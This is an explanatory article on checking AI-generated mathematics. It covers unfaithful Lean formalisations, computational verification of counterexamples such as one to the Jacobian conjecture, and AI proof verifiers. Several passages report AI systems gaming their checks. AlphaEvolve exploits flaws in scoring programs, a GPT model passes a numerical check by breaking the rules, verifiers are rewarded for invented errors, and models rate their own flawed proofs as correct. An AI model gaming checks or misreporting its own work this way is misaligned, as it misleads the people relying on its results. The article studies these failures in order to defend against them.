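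Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover this mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the missing hypothesis and also wants to assume that b ≤ a, which is harmless because a and b play the same role, but types c ≤ a instead. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is greater than aⁿ, which is at least cⁿ, and Lean will accept this short proof even though the statement is no longer Fermat's last theorem. Tao warned in February 2026 that errors in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim "on a technicality", particularly if AI wrote both the statement and the proof.

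Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean version misrepresents the source | 140 (48%) | A missing hypothesis or a wrong quantifier |
| The writer misunderstood how Lean represents something | 103 (35%) | Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 (8%) | "For all N" where the source means all large N |
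| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "Equal to" where the original has "at most" |
| The writer misjudged Lean's syntax | 9 (3%) | Misplaced brackets |
| The source contains a mathematical error | 1 (under 1%) | A missing upper bound that makes the problem trivial |

In 87% of these cases (the first, second and fifth rows), the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation. The other errors came from the source, and correcting them sometimes improved the original statement. For example, Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by certain powers. Several attempts to state it in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions. One condition excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same such power, since the answer for those is trivially no.

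The 291 cases are only the ones people noticed. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than the intended claim. A proof of one of those three would pass every kernel check without proving the intended claim.

A paper's Lean code may also openly prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume that it does.

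### Errors inside definitions

A theorem can look right and still be wrong because of a definition it uses. One definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none. Someone who read only the theorem would have seen the sensible name `HasOddCoeffs` and missed the error. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the degree.

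Many research problems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. According to Buzzard, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for *Formal Conjectures* relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. This code includes the cycle class map, which assigns a class to each of the smaller shapes in the conjecture. If an error in the added code made 0 the only Hodge class, the conjecture would become trivial, but the last few lines of the statement would look the same.

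The classification of finite simple groups shows how much a short statement can depend on its definitions. Simple groups are groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones, and the theorem lists all the finite ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The Lean statement in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) begins by saying that a finite simple group is cyclic of prime order or belongs to one of the other types, and nearly all the content is in the definitions of those types. Most of the sporadic groups are defined by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. One wrong exponent in an equation can define a different group.

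In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the code's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

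That evidence makes it very unlikely that the list is missing a group, assuming "finite" and "simple" are defined correctly, but it provides almost no assurance that every group on the list belongs there. If a faulty definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and added extra groups to the list, the statement would still be true and provable, though weaker than the classification.

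### Ways to check a formal statement

The basic method is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it uses from outside Mathlib. *Formal Conjectures* requires a reviewer to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 conjectures in their benchmark from that collection. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom read each translation. Expert reading works for statements of a few lines, but reading the 5,600 lines behind the classification is a large job that apparently nobody has finished.

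It also helps if somebody other than the solver writes the statement, before a proof exists. In a 2024 discussion of the classification on the Lean community's Zulip chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), Johan Commelin argued that people should write the statement by hand even if AI supplies the proof. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture, the Hopf problem and the Navier-Stokes problem when AI-assisted solutions appeared in 2026. OpenAI's Lean proof about Navier-Stokes uses the collection's statement and changes only technical details such as imports and notation, so the statement could not have been shaped to fit the proof. The tool Comparator can confirm that a submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy.

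An existing formal statement can still be wrong. When Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove Erdős problem 124, the formal statement included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proved the version without it. This suggests that deleting a doubtful hypothesis and seeing whether the proof still compiles is an easy test for any formal proof. The test could not have caught the other flaw in problem 124, which Feng and colleagues trace to the wording of the question itself.

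Another method is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the source. The translator should not know which theorem to expect. Someone who sees the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may write down Fermat's last theorem from memory and overlook how the Lean statement treats zero, so it is better to remove names and comments first. The definitions need translating as well, because otherwise `HasOddCoeffs` will be translated as "has odd coefficients" even if it is defined differently.

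Testing catches many errors that readers miss. A contributor to *Formal Conjectures* who adds a definition should also prove simple facts about it, and such facts make up 36% of the collection. For example, one can test the definition of a sporadic group by proving that the group has the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. The proof would fail if a mistyped equation had changed the group's size. Similarly, if a formal conjecture contradicts a special case that mathematicians have already settled, one of its definitions is wrong. But a definition can pass all such tests and still be wrong in other cases. Some objects are also too big to test directly, such as the largest sporadic group, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

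Automated provers can look for unexpected flaws in a statement. Google DeepMind regularly has its system AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. A quick proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement. Failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the statement is right, since a subtly wrong version of a hard problem may be just as hard to prove.

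Language models can compare a formal statement with its source one property at a time. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, had GPT-5.4-mini check whether every symbol has a counterpart in the source or the library, whether each formal statement matches its source sentence, and whether any of the source's claims are missing. A further check tested whether the conclusion follows from the premises. They then compared the model's judgments on individual statements with those of human annotators.

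| Check of statements against their source | Undergraduate problems (ProofNet) | Competition problems (miniF2F) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| False pass rate | 73.3% | 9.8% |
| False rejection rate | 0.6% | 5.3% |

On the undergraduate problems, the model agreed with the annotators nine times out of ten but passed almost three-quarters of the unfaithful statements. Agreement was still high because few of the statements were unfaithful. Xu and colleagues call the share of unfaithful statements that the model passed the false negative rate, because they count a rejection as a positive.

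The check still helped. Without it, the system returned an unfaithful translation that passed all the remaining checks for 15.2% of undergraduate problems, up from 9.0%. Both figures are probably too low, because another model judged which translations were unfaithful, and it missed 72% of those the annotators had identified. Adding more checks by the same model may not help much, because the check for missing claims missed 92% of the unfaithful translations that the statement check had missed.

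GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and stronger ones may do better. But the false pass rate was more than seven times as high on one set of problems as on the other, so a good result on competition problems is weak evidence of how well the checks work on research mathematics. Until somebody measures them on research-level statements, a rejection is a good reason to look again, but an expert still needs to read the statements that pass.

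## Checking constructions and counterexamples by computation

Once the statement is settled, a checker can skip the proof if the solution is a finite object and a short program can test every property it needs. Passing those tests is enough to show that the object is a solution.

### What a program can settle

The Collatz conjecture shows where checking by computation works and where it doesn't. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. For example, 6 goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

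A positive integer that came back to itself without reaching 1 would refute the Collatz conjecture, and a program could confirm this by following the loop once. Such loops exist among the negative integers. For example, −5 leads to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that extensive testing has found no counterexample to a claim about infinitely many cases. The tests don't prove the claim, because they cover only finitely many of those cases.

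A counterexample could also be a number whose sequence grows forever. Computing terms of the sequence could never confirm this, because the sequence might still come down later. A counterexample of this kind needs a proof, even when the number itself is known.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian matrix contains the rate of change of each output with respect to each input. For the second map, its rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), and its determinant is 1. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map is reversible near that point.

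The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on social media, found using the AI model Claude Fable 5. It is a map F that sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

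- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), the three outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the outputs are

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

No map can undo F, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points.

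It remains to show that the determinant is constant. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, breaks F into five simpler maps applied in sequence, so the determinant of F is the product of their determinants.

| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, s, t), where s = xy and t = x²z | x³ |
| (x, s, t) → (x, g, u), where g = 2 − 3s − t and u = 1 + s | 1 |
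| (x, g, u) → (x, g, w), where w = gu | g |
| (x, g, w) → (C, P, Q), where C = gx, P = 4w − 3w² + 2g and Q = w² − w³ + gw | 2g² |
| (C, P, Q) → (Q/C², P/C, C) | −1/C³ |

The product is −2g³x³/C³, which equals −2 because C = gx. Dividing by C requires C ≠ 0, but a polynomial that equals −2 wherever C ≠ 0 equals −2 everywhere.

Nobody needs to follow this derivation to check the result. A free computer algebra system can do it with this Python script:

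```
from sympy import *
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
u, v = 1 + x*y, 4 + 3*x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*v,
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*v,
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
print(F.subs({x: 0, y: 0, z: Rational(-1, 4)}).T)
print(F.subs({x: 1, y: Rational(-3, 2), z: Rational(13, 2)}).T)
```

Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does the check in three lines of Mathematica, and typing the formulas takes longer than running the program. The first line of output is −2, and the other two give the same point.

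Finding the map was much harder. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the determinant of a typical map of this degree has over a thousand coefficients that would all have to be zero. The map itself has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

The counterexample also works in every dimension above three, since the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Gao notes that it holds there for maps of degree up to 100, which again leaves infinitely many degrees open.

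### Finite checks of infinite claims

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. A single zero off this line would have refuted the hypothesis. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on it, but infinitely many remained unchecked, and the hypothesis was not proved until November 2026.

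A pattern can hold in every case anyone has tested and still fail. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x, is too high for every x at which anyone has computed both numbers. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x.

A finite check is enough to prove a general claim if a theorem guarantees that the claim follows from the cases checked. For example, the determinant of F is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it equals −2 at all 3,375 points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 14, it equals −2 everywhere.

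Other constructions come as a recipe for infinitely many objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring program picks out the best results. One task was to find small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The coordinates are remainders on division by a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a recipe for sets of at most

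p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points, and a program can check that set directly, but it can't check every p.

The AI system Deep Think wrote general proofs of the formulas for the sets' sizes. The researchers compared the formulas with computed sizes for several primes, and in one case AlphaProof produced a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the researchers checked the proof by hand because there was no exact formula to compare with and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof.

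A program cannot always check a counterexample. The construction that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, for example, needs a proof. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, the counterexamples that models found only on the third attempt typically needed longer arguments to show that they were counterexamples.

### Making the check reliable

Rounding can make a near miss look like a counterexample. To nine significant figures, 1782¹² + 1841¹² and 1922¹² are both 2.54121026 × 10³⁹, and if they were exactly equal, they would contradict Fermat's last theorem. They can't be equal, because the sum is odd and 1922¹² is even. A program that computes with whole numbers and fractions, as the script above does, avoids this problem.

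For numbers such as π and √2, a program can use interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. For example, √2 + √3 is between 3.146 and 3.148, and π is between 3.141 and 3.142, so they are different. If the intervals overlap, the numbers may or may not be equal, and more precision alone can't prove that they are.

A theorem can sometimes show that a construction works even though its coordinates are rounded. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. With rounded coordinates, the spheres may seem to overlap slightly. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that an arrangement with no overlap exists nearby.

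A second program guards against bugs in the first. Ideally, someone else writes it from the problem statement using different software. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's map in the proof assistant Isabelle within days. They also proved that the formulas in their Jacobian matrix are the true derivatives, so the result doesn't depend on a computer algebra system. Two programs can still share a weakness. Machine Logic describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also passed an independent checker.

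The program should also reject objects that are known to fail. Changing the last sign in F, from −x³z to +x³z, gives a map whose determinant is −2 at (0, 0, 0) but −8 at (1, 0, 1). A program that computed the determinant only at (0, 0, 0) would accept both maps, so running it on the altered map would expose the mistake.

The author should publish the object itself in a machine-readable form. Readers can then write their own checks instead of trusting the author's.

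### Loopholes in scoring programs

Flaws in a checking program matter more when a search system proposes the candidates than when a mathematician does. The system may try millions of candidates and keep those with the highest scores, including any that score well because of a flaw. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon".

It happened on the first problem they tried, which was to find a nonnegative function f with a high score. The score is the smallest area under the product f(x)f(x + t), over all shifts t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the area under f. A theorem shows that no function can score above 0.411.

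The scoring program estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimates and got an impossibly high score. For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A function that is 100 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 100 and a true area of 0.

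The researchers did not repair this scoring program, but they described a fix, which is to allow only step functions with limited heights and a fixed step width. The areas are then finite sums. Between consecutive multiples of the step width, the area changes linearly with the shift, so the program can find the smallest area by checking finitely many shifts. On related problems, this approach improved all the previous bounds, including lowering the upper bound on one constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

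Checking a condition only at selected points creates a similar loophole. For example, (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) is negative between 0.1 and 0.2, but a program that tests only multiples of 0.1 will find no negative value. For a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast scoring program that uses rounded numbers, which they call leaky, and a slower one that uses exact fractions. It makes sense to search with the fast program and accept only results that pass the slow one.

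Even exact arithmetic doesn't help if the program scores the wrong thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to make sure the score reflects the intended mathematics.

### Benchmarks of open problems

Programs like these can also grade AI systems on problems that nobody has solved. The research group Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The collection reached 50 problems in July 2026, each with its own checking program.

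One problem was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally lists the problem as solved by AI in August 2026, crediting Claude and three people. A team using AI also solved a problem about M₂₃, one of the sporadic groups, but its members could not clearly separate their own ideas from the AI's.

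The checking programs have had faults. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because the programs might not recognise correct solutions, and another in September because the smallest counterexample might be too big to check. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI looks for such faults by running the programs on similar problems with known solutions. The programs are not public, but anyone can buy access.

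*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a public collection of 113 problems, ten of them already solved. The best model, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 problems, including six open ones, and experts confirmed those six solutions.

Many HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only as a decimal. The program accepts a formula if its value matches the decimal to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 when rounded to 29 significant figures, but the two are not equal.

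Models can also match the digits without finding a formula, for instance by computing the original integral numerically. Another version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules. A language model screens out such answers, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

Both benchmarks leave out most of mathematics, because most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Leech and colleagues count only 78 (21%) of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release as settled by a counterexample. FrontierMath: Open Problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where answers are more often finite objects. Its programs can confirm that an object works, but cannot show that none exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution the programs could accept.

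Adamczewski and Bloom avoid these limits in FrontierMath Erdős by asking for a Lean proof of each conjecture or of its negation. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 conjectures, and the other four systems scored zero. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

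## Using AI models to search a proof for errors

An AI verifier can read the written proofs that a scoring program can't check. How people set it up strongly affects how often it accepts invalid proofs or rejects valid ones.

### Asking one model for a verdict

The simplest method is to give a language model the problem and the whole proof and ask whether the proof is correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests several checkers on 21 proofs of research-level statements, ten of them invalid. GPT-5.4 caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs with this method.

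The invalid proofs that GPT-5.4 missed were tidy, plausible arguments that relied on false claims in areas where the model had limited knowledge. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness at university level when it compared seven AI judges with human experts. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

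Models also report errors that aren't there. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them the model was too strict, usually because it treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A model can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When the model's reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the 11 model settings tested.

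A model's verdict on a proof can change from one run to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. GPT-5.4 checked the same ten invalid proofs in each of three trials and rejected them in 23 of the 30 checks. Since 23 is not a multiple of three, its verdict on at least one proof must have changed between trials.

### Voting over several runs

One remedy is to ask the same question many times and reject the proof if the share of "incorrect" verdicts reaches some threshold. The results depend heavily on the threshold. If a model wrongly rejects a valid proof in 5% of runs, independently each time, a rule that rejects a proof after any one objection in 16 runs would reject about 56% of valid proofs, because 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56. A rule that requires all 16 runs to object would pass most proofs whose errors the model notices only sometimes.

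Nie and colleagues used OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-120b to test both rules on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to questions from First Proof, 59 of them invalid. They allowed a false rejection rate of at most 5%. Rejecting a solution after any objection exceeded that limit. Requiring all 16 runs to object stayed within it but caught only about 30% of the invalid solutions. The best threshold in between caught 35.9%.

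Adding more runs to the vote hardly helps. When Nie and colleagues went from 16 runs to 64, the share of invalid solutions caught stayed at about 36%. Extra runs give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a particular proof, but they don't change how often it does. If a model rejects a flawed proof in 20% of runs and a valid one in 30%, three runs may rank the valid proof higher by luck, but a thousand will almost certainly rank the flawed one higher.

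Separate runs of a verifier can make many of the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If its runs had been independent, only 19% of valid proofs would have passed eight in a row. In fact, 79.4% did, so the runs must have mostly rejected the same valid proofs. The runs disagreed more about invalid proofs, and rejecting a proof if any run rejected it raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77.0% to 85.0%. Repetition helps only with errors that a model detects some of the time.

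Runs can also be used to generate arguments for different verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) have a model write an argument for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, giving more ratings to those for the marks that look most promising. This reduced the grading error by 14% compared with ProofGrader, Ma and colleagues' marker, which combines several runs. The method still relies on one model's judgment throughout.

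### Writing out every step

Another approach is to make the model write out the proof in more detail than its author did. If a step is sound, the model should be able to supply the missing argument. If it can't, the step deserves suspicion. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* works as follows:

1. It splits the text into single deductions and marks each one "open".
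2. For an open step, it writes a fuller derivation of the same conclusion by the same route. It lists what the derivation takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside, and which trivial rules it uses.
3. For every outside result, it writes down the exact statement, gives a proof or a precise source, and explains why the result applies.
4. It marks the step "verified" if the derivation is complete. It marks the step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it then looks again to make sure the objection isn't a quibble. Otherwise the step stays open, and the agent may split it into smaller ones.
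5. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

A proof might say "f is continuous on the interval, so f has a maximum". The agent has to write down the theorem this step uses, including the condition that the interval is closed and bounded, and then find where the proof establishes that condition. A model that judges only whether the sentence sounds right may never check the condition.

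The agent can search online, but its instructions limit it to textbooks and papers directly related to the problem. Without this restriction, it might find a theorem that roughly fits and use it to patch a bad step. It would then be checking its own repaired proof instead of the one it was given.

The 21 test proofs address questions from First Proof. The 11 valid ones are AI-written proofs that experts accepted. Eight of the ten invalid ones are AI answers in which the mathematicians who set the questions had found clear errors. A rejection counted as correct only if the checker also located an error. The table gives averages over three trials.

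| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent (using Codex 5.4) | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught every invalid proof in every trial, including one by Aletheia that the other three checkers repeatedly accepted. It failed to verify three valid proofs, all because of conventions that specialists don't write down.

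One of these proofs concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the agent did not assume it. The agent verified the proof after receiving the reference solution.

The other two proofs answer the same question, and both divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which makes the division impossible. Experts assume that the matrices used in practice have positive diagonals. All three rejections are mistakes, but they are useful because a specialist who reads the objection can supply the missing assumption in a sentence.

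The test is weak evidence that the full method is needed. A simpler method, which read sentence by sentence with nearly the same prompts but kept no record of sources, also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21. Compared with the simpler method, the agent rejected one more invalid proof and accepted one fewer valid one. The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, but with so few proofs its false pass rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

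Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The paper suggests that the model may have seen discussions of First Proof in training, which is plausible because the material is public. The conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, says more cautiously that the tests suggest a need for detailed derivations and controlled sources.

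### Judging each proposed error separately

Judging an objection is easier than finding one, and Nie and colleagues use this in OSVERIFY, a system they published in October 2026. One stage looks for as many possible errors as it can, and another decides which are real and serious.

1. **Split the text.** A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, then divides each part again unless it is already a single piece of reasoning. With the usual limit of two rounds, this gives up to seven texts to examine: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.
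2. **Propose errors.** A model lists possible errors in each text. It always sees the problem and the full solution too, so it is less likely to object to something explained elsewhere. Each objection has to identify the passage, explain what is wrong and explain how this damages the result. When examining the whole solution, the model also looks for missing parts, such as one direction of an "if and only if".
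3. **Judge each error.** A model called the validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the judgment 16 times.
4. **Score the solution.** The score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any single error received.

If p(e) is the share of "substantial" verdicts for a proposed error e, the system rejects the solution when

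max p(e) ≥ t,

where the maximum is over all proposed errors and t is a threshold. For example, suppose three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" verdicts out of 16. The score is 15/16, so the system rejects the solution if t is 14/16. It uses the maximum instead of the average because one fatal error is enough to sink a proof. The drawback is that one false objection can sink a valid proof if the validator keeps believing it.

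Nie and colleagues used votes from gpt-oss-120b to test whether judging single errors is easier than judging whole solutions. An invalid solution received more votes for rejection than a valid one with a probability of about 0.68. When the model judged proposed errors instead, a substantial error scored higher than one that was minor or not real with a probability of about 0.90. The comparison depends on GPT-6 Astra's judgments of which proposed errors were substantial.

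The next table shows the share of invalid solutions rejected when at most 5% of valid ones could be.

| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | FirstProof-Eval (research) | Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| OSVERIFY | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| OSVERIFY with a trained validator | 62.3% | 89.6% |

On FirstProof-Eval, experts would have to read about 38 of the 59 invalid solutions after voting, 25 after OSVERIFY, and 22 after OSVERIFY with the trained validator. Training helped much more on Putnam100, which resembles the training data.

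Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models because they wanted to imitate a situation in which the problem is too hard for the checker, and the newest models might be able to solve the test problems themselves. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many errors a leading model would catch. With GPT-5 mini, another weak model, the share rejected on FirstProof-Eval rose from 42.6% with voting to 60.0% with OSVERIFY.

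The figures for FirstProof-Eval are also less precise than they look. The set has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows just one false rejection. And the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the result, which tends to make every method look better than it is.

They checked this on Putnam problems, using 100 other valid solutions to choose the threshold. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because some valid solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection and the threshold could not be set any higher. OSVERIFY therefore kept its advantage in this fairer test, at least on competition problems.

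### Using OSVERIFY on new research

To check new mathematics, Nie and colleagues switched OSVERIFY to leading commercial models and ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions hold after revision, so the mistakes were gaps or incorrect details. The system can therefore find real errors in research papers, but this test doesn't show how many false objections experts would also have to read.

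OSVERIFY also helped settle three conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a framework that connects integrals of certain highly symmetric functions with special values of functions from number theory. Two of the conjectures are that an object called the Plancherel algebra is commutative and that a deformed version of it is flat, which roughly means that it varies without sudden jumps. The third is a relation that mathematicians had previously proved only under extra assumptions.

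An AI problem solver produced candidate proofs and used OSVERIFY's objections to decide which ones to abandon or revise. Experts confirmed the proofs that finally passed. A verifier used this way can be valuable even if it misses some errors, because a person still checks the proofs it passes, and its correct objections keep the solver from building on mistakes.

The clearest comparison between OSVERIFY and current models comes from a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. In an earlier version of the paper, OSVERIFY found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that strong models can miss the same error in a dozen reviews.

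### Training a verifier without solutions

Training a verifier requires proofs with known verdicts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed how to get them without reference solutions. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

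The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 gets full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians rated a set of these criticisms, and the second model learned from their ratings to judge whether each reported problem exists and justifies the score. The verifier's reward then became

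(1 − |s′ − s|) × q,

where q is the second model's rating of the criticisms. A correct score of 0 for an invented reason now earns little or nothing. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The ratings come from the second model itself, so they are not independent evidence of the improvement.

With both models, the researchers could label new proofs automatically. The verifier reviews each proof many times, and the second model checks every review that reports a problem. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the second model confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and in quality checks its labels agreed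 well with experts' judgments.

A score of 1 is the weak point, because it means only that the verifier found no errors. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, proofs containing it enter the training data as correct and may reinforce the weakness. Occasional expert checks can reveal this, but only if the experts read proofs that passed as well as those that failed.

Shao and colleagues also found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the model's assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof then receives up to 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, and nothing if it rates the proof as complete.

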